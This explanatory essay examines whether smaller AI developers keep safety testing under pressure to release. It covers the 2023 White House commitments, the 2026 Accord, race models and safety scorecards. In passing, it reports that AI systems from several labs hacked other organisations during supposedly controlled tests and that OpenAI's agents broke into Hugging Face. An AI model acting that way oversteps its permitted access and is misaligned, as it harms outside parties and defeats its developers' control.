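# Whether smaller AI developers can be trusted to keep safety practices under pressure to release

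## The White House pledges and the companies outside them

An AI developer's safety practices are the steps it takes to keep its models from doing serious harm. It tests a model before release, guards the files that hold the model, builds safeguards against misuse, reports incidents, and reserves the power to delay a release. A small group of companies, most of them very large, have voluntarily promised the White House to follow such practices. Sixteen did so under President Biden in 2023 and 2024, and six under President Trump in September 2026. Most companies that train AI models, adapt them or sell products that run on them have made no such promise, and some would earn money sooner by cutting their testing short.

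A model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer produces through training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Some developers publish the weights, which is called an open-weights release, and nobody can recall the model once other people have downloaded it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model do harm, so that the developer finds the faults before users do.

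### Three kinds of smaller developer

A smaller developer is any company, other than the few largest AI firms, that trains or adapts AI models or builds products on them. These companies have little in common, and reasonable expectations of each depend mostly on how much of the model it controls.

A model trainer makes its own general-purpose model from scratch, as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Moonshot AI in China do. Smaller companies can still build strong models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, counts Moonshot among the Chinese developers whose open-weight releases keep arriving close behind the best American models. All five safety practices apply to a model trainer in full. Nobody has tested its model before, so the company has to find out for itself what the model can do, including things it never set out to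 teach, such as helping with a cyberattack. If the company plans to publish the weights, the decision to release is its last control over the model, because anyone who downloads them can train the safeguards away.

A model adapter takes an existing model, usually one with open weights, and trains it further. In 2025, Nous Research made most of its Hermes 4 models from Meta's Llama, and Perplexity, better known for its search product, retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Guarding the weights matters less when the starting model is already public. Testing is still important because extra training can unintentionally weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so the original developer's test results do not carry over to the changed model.

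An application company sells a product that runs on another company's model. Examples are Harvey, which makes an assistant for lawyers, and Lovable, which turns written descriptions into working software. These companies do not hold the model's weights, so they have none to protect. They can test their products with the instructions, tools and data they give the model, and with the kinds of people who will use them. A model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once a product lets it send email or open a client's files. Complaints reach the application company first, so incident reporting means telling both the model's supplier and the customers. Application companies can also hold back a launch, though the supplier may later replace the model.

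A company can belong to more than one kind. Perplexity adapts models and also sells a product that uses other companies' models, which is a reason to sort products before companies. This overlap is also a reason to treat any total number of "AI companies" with care. A total that includes every firm with a product built on someone else's model would cover a large part of the software industry, far more than a total that includes only firms that train models.

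### The 2023 commitments

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Eight more followed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined on 26 July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

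The July signers agreed to the text in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Each company undertook to:

1. red-team its models, using both its own staff and outsiders, for dangers that include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, self-copying and bias;
2. share information with other companies and with governments about risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get past safeguards;
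3. protect unreleased weights, by giving access only to staff who need it, storing the weights securely and watching for insiders who might leak them;
4. reward outsiders who find and report faults, through bounties, contests or prizes;
5. develop watermarks or other marks of origin, so that people can tell when sound or images come from AI;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the safety tests behind the release;
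7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build advanced AI that helps with large problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

The eighth promise is to build more AI, which hardly counts as a safety practice. A more serious weakness is that signers agreed to test their models and publish results, but not to hold a model back if the results were bad. Delay is the practice that matters most to anyone worried about pressure to release. The White House's introduction to the list mentions a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, but none of the eight promises turns that duty into a commitment to delay.

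Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did. The researchers scored the 16 signers on their public record, and the average was 53%. The signers said they intended the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. President Biden's executive order on AI has since been rescinded, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' commitments.

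Between July and September, the White House changed which models the promises covered, and the change was large for smaller developers. In July, promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, meaning those already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied them to models more powerful than the signer's own best.

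Suppose the strongest model on the market scores 100 on some measure of ability and a smaller company's best model scores 60. The company could release models scoring 70, 80 and 95 under the July wording without having to red-team any of them. Under the September wording, it would have to red-team the model scoring 70 and each later model that beat its previous best. The July wording made sense for companies at the front of the field, but if Cohere or Stability AI had signed it, the model-specific promises might never have applied to them.

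The September wording also has gaps that a rule for smaller companies would need to close. It doesn't cover a cheaper or altered version that is no stronger than the company's existing best model, even if the alteration removed a safeguard. A start-up's first model has no earlier model to be compared with. An application company produces no models, so the promises about models don't apply to it.

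The White House seems to have recognised part of this problem. In September it added a sentence acknowledging that companies' responsibilities differ with their role in developing AI, and it softened the red-teaming list so that each subject applied only where relevant to the model's abilities and use. All the signers still made the same eight promises. Wang and colleagues object that some of these fit some signers badly, such as the promise to tighten security around model weights, which was asked of companies that mostly do not develop models. They propose separate commitments for each layer of the supply chain, which would mean roughly one set for trainers, one for adapters and one for application companies.

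### The 2026 Accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the day they met for lunch at the White House. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title does not limit the Accord to future systems. The document is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the name used in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Later announcements list SpaceX in place of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX.

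AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) puts the text at under 400 words. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of its four steps. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls must deal with cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and with models that break into other people's computer systems. An internal team must have the authority to ensure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems they reveal. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the arrangement. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

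The 2023 commitments listed actions for companies to take, while the Accord mostly sets out who checks their work. This fixes one fault of the earlier pledge, at least on paper. But each company still decides which tests to run and how bad a result must be to stop a launch, and none of the four steps requires it to publish its auditor's findings. Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already taking some of these steps in one form or another, or had promised to.

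There is no penalty for breaking the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reported that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and AFP found no stated way to hold a company liable for a breach. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer interviewed by AFP, asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. He also thought that companies cannot simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation grow. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

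The Accord had no timetable until 3 December 2026, when the White House published one after its AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee by the same day. An outsider can check fairly easily whether a company has hired an auditor. However, Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every one of these dates before any auditor has completed an assessment.

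### Large companies outside, small companies inside

Some large companies did not sign the 2026 pledge, and some smaller ones signed in 2023, so the two lists of signatories do not separate large, careful companies from small, careless ones. More than 30 people attended the September 2026 meeting, according to AFP, and six companies signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were both there, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, but neither company signed. Microsoft develops its own models and holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023, Inflection signed in the first round and Stability AI in the second. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O’Brien, grouped Inflection with the AI labs, apart from the "established tech giants" that signed in the same round.

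The Accord also includes fewer companies than the 2023 commitments did. Five of its six companies were among the 16 that signed in 2023, and xAI is the only newcomer. The other 11 earlier signers are missing, and none of the six is a smaller developer. According to the reports that Stan cites, Mark Zuckerberg came up with the Accord and circulated the draft. He described it as something "that the whole industry could come to". By December, the published timetable still covered only the original six.

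A company may be outside a White House arrangement through no choice of its own. The administration has a separate, unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that unnamed smaller companies attended the August 2026 meeting about it, but Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Some feared losing customers to closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. Whether a company has signed a pledge is therefore weak evidence about its conduct, because it may not have been able to join and the pledge carries no penalties.

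### What the question asks

Whether smaller developers "can be trusted" is too vague a question to answer without specifying what they are trusted to do. The hard case is a company that already has some safety practices and must decide whether to keep them when a rival has just launched, money is running short or a customer is waiting. The practices also differ by type of company. A model trainer might skip a test for dangerous abilities, while an application company might give its product access to customers' email before anyone has tested how it could be abused.

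Whether a company can be trusted also depends on who is judging it, and the same company could reasonably satisfy one party and not another. A large buyer can ask to see test results and write conditions into a contract. An investor may have a seat on the board. A regulator has whatever powers the law provides, and a citizen can usually see only what the company chooses to publish.

No AI developer, large or small, meets a perfect standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all admitted that their systems hacked other organisations during what were supposed to be controlled tests. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The large companies also differ in their commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed both pledges, Microsoft and Amazon only the first, and xAI only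 the second. A smaller developer might compare badly with the most careful of these companies and well with the least careful, so anyone who claims that smaller companies are less trustworthy has to say which large company they mean.

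## Why a smaller company may gain by releasing before testing is finished

Most young AI companies spend more than they earn and cover the difference by selling new shares to investors every year or two, in a funding round. A company that runs out of cash before its next round closes usually has to shut down or sell itself cheaply. A successful launch brings in customers and revenue that the company can show investors, so delaying it for safety tests can cost far more than the tests themselves.

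### One company's decision

A hypothetical company has a new model that is ready except for its last safety tests, which would take three months and cost $1 million. If the company launches now, it has a 60% chance of closing its next funding round. If it waits, the chance is 45%, because it will have less cash and a rival may have signed up its customers. The company is worth $200 million if the round closes and nothing if it fails. These numbers are illustrative.

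Waiting costs the owners 15% of $200 million, which is $30 million, plus $1 million for the tests. The total is $31 million.

The tests also reduce the chance of a serious incident, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. Suppose they cut that chance from 2% to 0.5%, and that the incident would do $5 billion of harm to other people. Waiting for the tests would then avert 1.5% of $5 billion, or $75 million, in expected harm.

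Very little of that $75 million reaches the owners. They can lose no more than the company itself, so an incident costs them at most $200 million and the tests save them at most 1.5% of that, or $3 million. (The true saving is smaller, since the company might have failed anyway.) The owners launch because $31 million is more than $3 million. If they had to bear everyone's losses, they would wait, because the tests would save them more than $75 million. Lawyers call a company like this, which could owe more than it owns, judgment-proof.

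The table changes one number at a time and shows the point at which the owners would rather wait. It still counts the full value of the company as theirs.

| Assumption | In the example | Owners wait if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of closing the round | 15 percentage points | 1 point or less |
| Fall in the chance of an incident that destroys the company | 1.5 points | about 15.5 points or more |
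| Owners' own loss from an incident | $200 million | about $2.1 billion or more |

The table omits the company's value because it hardly affects the result. If the company were worth $2 billion, waiting would cost $301 million and save the owners at most $30 million, so they would still gain by releasing early. This is because waiting lowers the chance of getting funded by 15 percentage points but lowers the chance of ruin by only 1.5.

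The 15-point penalty is the most doubtful figure, and its cause matters as much as its size. If the chance falls only because the company would run short of cash, a bridge loan of a few million dollars would protect $30 million of expected value, so the existing investors would have good reason to make it. If it falls because a rival would take the customers, extra cash would not bring them back.

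The conflict between the owners and everyone else also disappears if the incident would do less than about $2 billion of harm. Launching now is then better for society as a whole, at least if the owners' $31 million counts in full. Not all of it should count, though, because the company's rival gains some of what the company loses by waiting.

Real companies also have options between launching fully and waiting three months. A company that runs the model on its own computers can start with a few dozen customers, keep testing, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It then has some sales to show investors, and fewer people are exposed to the model than in a full launch. A company that publishes the weights can't limit who uses the model or withdraw it in this way.

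### Races between several companies

The penalty for waiting, which the example treats as fixed, depends in practice on what rivals do, and they are making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. It describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, with one winner.

Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a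 team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have chosen safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is s × e × ε/μ. But it also adds a risk ε of wrecking the project in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(e × n). If that fraction is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

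More teams and more enmity therefore push safety down. A larger μ pushes it up, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case where each team knows its own capability and the case where each knows everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
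|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information about capability raises the danger because a team can then see when it needs to take risks. A team that knows it is weak makes up for it by dropping precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be safe without risking its lead only if the runner-up is far behind.

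Adding teams can lower the risk. With μ at 5, enmity at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from about 3% to 1.3%. This happens because only weak teams skimp on safety here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The parameter μ is the useful part of this model for smaller developers. Companies that adapt the same open-weights model start with nearly the same capability, so saving a few weeks on testing could easily decide who launches first. The assumption of a single winner fits smaller developers badly, since many can sell similar products at the same time. Teams in the model also cut safety even though a disaster leaves the team that caused it with nothing.

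### Repeated choices and catching up

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race with many rounds. In each round a company plays safe, which costs money, or unsafe, which is free and faster. Companies compete for a small benefit in each round and a large prize at the end. A company that plays unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains, and the risk grows with the share of rounds it has played unsafe. If inspectors catch it playing unsafe, it earns nothing that round.

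Some simulated companies always play safe, some never do, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Over time companies imitate whichever strategy has been earning more. When the race is short and the final prize dwarfs everything else, the outcome depends on the setback risk and on how much faster unsafe companies move. A company that needs six months to build a model and three to test it moves 1.5 times as fast if it skips the tests. At that speed there are three zones:

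- Below a setback risk of about 33%, companies play unsafe and do better, on average, than if all had played safe.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better playing safe, but they end up playing unsafe. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone.
- Above 78%, the risk is high enough to make safe play the norm without any rules.

The lower limit is 1 − 1/1.5. Below it, the extra speed makes up for occasional ruin. The upper limit is 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5). The 3 is there because an unsafe company wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half the prize against an unsafe one, which adds up to three times the half that each company gets when both are safe.

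The imaginary company's 2% risk is well within the lowest zone, where Han and colleagues think regulation could do harm by holding back useful work. But they measure welfare as the average payoff of the companies in the race, and their extension to shared setbacks spreads the damage among those same companies. Neither the measure nor the extension includes the $5 billion of harm to hospitals and patients, which is the whole reason for wanting the tests, so I don't think being in the lowest zone justifies skipping them.

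*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes later work by the same group on penalties. Punishing all unsafe conduct reduced it in the dilemma zone but also suppressed beneficial innovation in the low-risk zone. Punishing it only where a company had made a voluntary commitment avoided that side effect, but a company that had made no commitment would escape the penalty.

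Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of the race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs. Playing safe moved a participant one step forward, while playing unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. A winner who had played unsafe could then lose everything, and the maximum risk of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

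The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People facing a 90% maximum risk played unsafe about as often as people facing 60%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The results reflected in the paper's title came from later exploratory analysis. The strongest of these is that people copied their rivals. For someone who had just played safe and was level in the race, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

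The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. The participants were also members of the public playing a short game in which unsafe play endangered nobody else. Still, a founder who has just watched a competitor launch could plausibly copy it.

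*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when that risk is low, but when it is high, the leader may do better to stop and let safety research catch up. Even then, the follower keeps racing until it draws level with the leader.

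In this model, the danger depends only on the most advanced system, so a follower's rush to release does no damage by itself. That assumption is reasonable for dangers that arise only at a new level of capability. It doesn't fit a smaller company whose weaker AI system has no working safeguards, or whose product can delete a customer's files.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and can use what they know only to decide how much risk to take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing and can respond to what they see each other do. When progress is hidden, a firm that breaks a truce gains a longer lead before its rival notices. Smaller developers launch repeatedly, so Fudenberg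 and Koh's model fits them better.

### Why companies do not simply agree to wait

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe responsible AI development as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. If every company finished its tests, none would lose customers to a rival that released before finishing its own. All the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to gain by being less careful. They can end up reducing safety until even the winner gains little.

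Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust one another, they gain a lot if all cooperate, they lose little if they cooperate and others don't, they gain little by cheating, and they all suffer if everyone cheats. Smaller developers fall short on at least two of these. There are hundreds of them, too many to know one another well enough for much trust. The company in the example also stands to lose $31 million if it waits while its rivals launch, and it would be more likely to go out of business.

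The argument assumes that going first is an advantage, and Askell and colleagues note that it may not be. A company that enters later can learn from the first company's research and mistakes, and it knows more about what customers and regulators want. Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that this is because regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. Drug companies still compete on speed while meeting a minimum standard of safety.

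*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three leading labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts in every field. The labs take 18 months when each decides alone, but would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interest. These figures rest on a hypothetical scenario, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the direction of the result matters more than its size.

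When one lab in the model slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. Adding labs makes each one move faster if the total danger stays the same. If each new lab brings its own danger, each lab may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. The 2026 Accord does not change the race in this model, because it sets up audits but leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

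Gan's less expected result is that if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real open-weights releases arrive late and leave out much of the research behind them, so publishing its weights does not take a smaller developer out of the race.

### Reasons for a small company to be careful

Business customers can make waiting the more profitable choice in this example. If a hospital or bank will not sign without test results, launching three months early brings in no revenue from it, so the company loses less by waiting. Suppose the results help the company win a contract that raises its chance of closing the round from 60% to 65%. Waiting then brings in an expected $10 million and costs $1 million. This works only if customers can tell good evidence from bad. Askell and colleagues doubt that most can, because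 even the developers of complex models have trouble measuring how safe those models are.

Competition between application companies can also encourage spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a market in which several competing firms use one supplier's AI model in their products. One of Tsoy's examples is a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents lose the agency money and damage its reputation, so an agency that prevents them can take business from its rivals. Competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The supplier, however, may spend too little, because the firms using its model keep part of the benefit.

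Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the firms in the model care about accidents only as far as accidents cost them money. The result therefore supports trusting application companies to deal with everyday faults that their own customers will notice, but not to prevent a rare attack on people who are not their customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that companies have too little reason to prevent harms to third parties, and that delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

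The example already accounts for the common argument that a start-up has to be careful because a single scandal could finish it, since the $3 million is based on an incident destroying the company completely. Fear of scandal changes the decision only when a ruinous scandal is fairly likely without the tests and the tests would prevent most of the danger. That could be true of a legal assistant that leaks clients' documents, but it is much less likely to be true of a model that one criminal in a million might use to write a virus.

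Less capable models generally give a criminal less help, which may be the best reason to worry less about many smaller companies. If the worst realistic incident would do $50 million of harm instead of $5 billion, the same tests would avert only $750,000 of expected harm, less than the tests cost. This reason does not apply to a model trainer close to the frontier, or to a model adapter that removes the safeguards from a strong model someone else built.

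Investors could give a company enough money to cover the testing period, or make part of their investment depend on finishing the tests, so that launching early would reduce the company's funding. An investor with shares in many AI companies has an extra reason to do this, since a disaster at one could frighten customers away from the others. Founders and staff also have motives besides money. To study a bad case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, but they say they do not find this realistic.

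### Whether only a rich company can afford to wait

Large companies face the same pressure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. OpenAI paused model training after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

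A larger company in this example would have more reason to finish testing, though it might still release early. A company that could pay for the full $5 billion of harm would save $75 million by testing, and its survival would not depend on the next funding round. But if its new model would earn $30 million a month in profit, a three-month delay would cost it $90 million, so it would also launch early.

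Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the delay was meant to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

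The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Its smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects this to make up some of the lost time, but far from all. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was just a normal gap between training runs, which nobody outside the company can easily rule out.

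Anthropic was in an unusually comfortable position to delay training. It had raised $81 billion on the stock market, in the largest share offering on record, and its shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the delay. They rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A share price can move for many reasons in a single day, but there was no sign that investors objected to the delay. Anthropic had also released two new models on 9 November, so its customers had something new to buy. And it was postponing the training of a future model, which is easier than holding back a finished product that customers are waiting for. Its separate decision to pause the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse is closer to the choice in the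 example.

The delay was bearable mostly because the company already had money in the bank and other products on sale, and a much smaller company can have both. An application company can hold back one risky feature and keep selling the rest. A model trainer that has just closed a round may have a year or more before it needs to impress investors again. The same company will find a three-month delay much harder when it has four months of cash left, so an investor or large customer who wants the tests finished should get a written promise while the company still has money.

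## What published scorecards show about large and small companies

The previous section's calculations describe hypothetical companies. The main public evidence about real companies comes from scorecards, in which researchers rate companies against a fixed list of questions. Most scorecards rely heavily on what the companies publish about themselves, so they measure disclosure more directly than they measure safety practices.

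### Sixteen companies and their 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues scored the companies that made the 2023 White House commitments by breaking the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports the results of adversarial testing. The average score was 53%. A company earned a point only if its own published material, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count.

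Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the team of four settled the rest by discussion. That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because just over half of the final scores were yes, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. A difference of one or two indicators between companies (3.3 percentage points each) therefore means little.

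The difference between groups was much larger. Six of the 16 companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%, and every member outscored every non-member. Membership earned each of them two points for sharing information through the forum. Without those two indicators, the averages would be about 73% and 42%, so most of the gap has another cause.

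Wang and colleagues also found that the first companies to sign, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, while those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. This is nearly the same finding as the previous one, because the July group consisted of the six forum members plus Inflection. The data therefore cannot separate the effect of signing early from anything else the forum members have in common.

Size is one thing they might have in common, but the ten companies outside the forum include Apple, Nvidia and IBM. A fairer test of size is to split those ten into six companies listed on the stock market (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce) and four start-ups (Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI). Wang and colleagues' scores then give these averages:

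| Promise | Forum members | Listed companies outside the forum | Start-ups outside the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 indicators | 74% | 42% | 39% |
| Red-teaming | 67% | 11% | 25% |
| Security of model weights | 44% | 17% | 0% |
| Public reporting | 81% | 55% | 54% |

Among companies outside the forum, size made little difference to the total score. Apple's very low score lowers the average for listed companies, but without Apple it would still be only 47%.

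The start-ups lead the listed companies in red-teaming because of three points, all for work with outside testers. Cohere earned its point by taking part in a public red-teaming contest. None of the four start-ups earned a point for internal red-teaming or for publishing safety evaluations. In practice, the point for safety evaluations required tests for severe dangers such as help with weapons, and Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia missed it too.

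The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI scores of 36.7% each, but its detailed table gives them 46.7% and 40%. The table is right, because only its figures produce the published group averages. With the figures in the text, the September average would be 44.6% only if Adobe had scored 50%, but Adobe earned 11 out of 30 points, which matches the 36.7% that the paper reports.

The average score for the security of model weights appears as both 17% and 22.9%. The higher figure includes full marks for Palantir, which the researchers gave by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. The average falls to 17% if Palantir gets zero instead. Without Palantir's default marks, the listed companies in the table above would score zero on this promise.

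### What a zero means

Inflection was small and signed in the first round, and it scored 36.7%. It said that an internal safety team tested its models and that outside experts had been hired to red-team them. It earned nothing for red-teaming because it did not show that the internal tests covered the required dangers or explain how the outside experts worked. It also earned nothing for weight security, because it restricted access to its data and code but did not mention its weights. Yet Inflection and Google were the only companies to earn the point for giving their trust and safety teams real power. Inflection's team could block malicious users, though that is a much smaller power than stopping a launch.

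Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last with 13.3%. It too described red-teaming without naming the dangers it tested for. Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, while every other company had had more than 15. The scoring rules also widened the gap between Apple and Inflection. Companies whose main models do not produce sound or images automatically received all four points for watermarking, so Inflection got four and Apple, which does make images with AI, got none. On the other 26 indicators, Inflection earned seven points and Apple four.

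A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may not follow the practice, or it may follow it but not disclose it, or describe it too vaguely to earn the point. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got a zero for internal red-teaming. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies can also have good reasons not to publish details, since a full account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them.

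This way of scoring probably hurts small companies most, because describing a practice takes about as much work at a small company as at a large one. Two full-time safety report writers would be 10% of a 20-person company but 0.1% of a 2,000-person company. Forum members also get help from the forum's technical reports, which are meant partly to make voluntary commitments easier to comply with. A start-up might sensibly have its only safety engineer test the model instead of writing up the last round of tests.

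Nobody has measured how large this bias is, but it cannot excuse all of the start-ups' low scores. They had promised to report publicly on their models, so not reporting breaks that promise. They still scored 27 percentage points below the forum members on public reporting.

Published material can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a positive action even if its other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A large company with hundreds of programmes has more chances to earn points this way.

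### Two newer indexes

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It combines public material up to 3 June 2026 with companies' answers to a survey. The survey partly avoids the problem of missing paperwork, because companies can describe practices they have never published. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators as a guide.

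No company did well in the 2026 AI Safety Index. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 points on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall, and Mistral came last.

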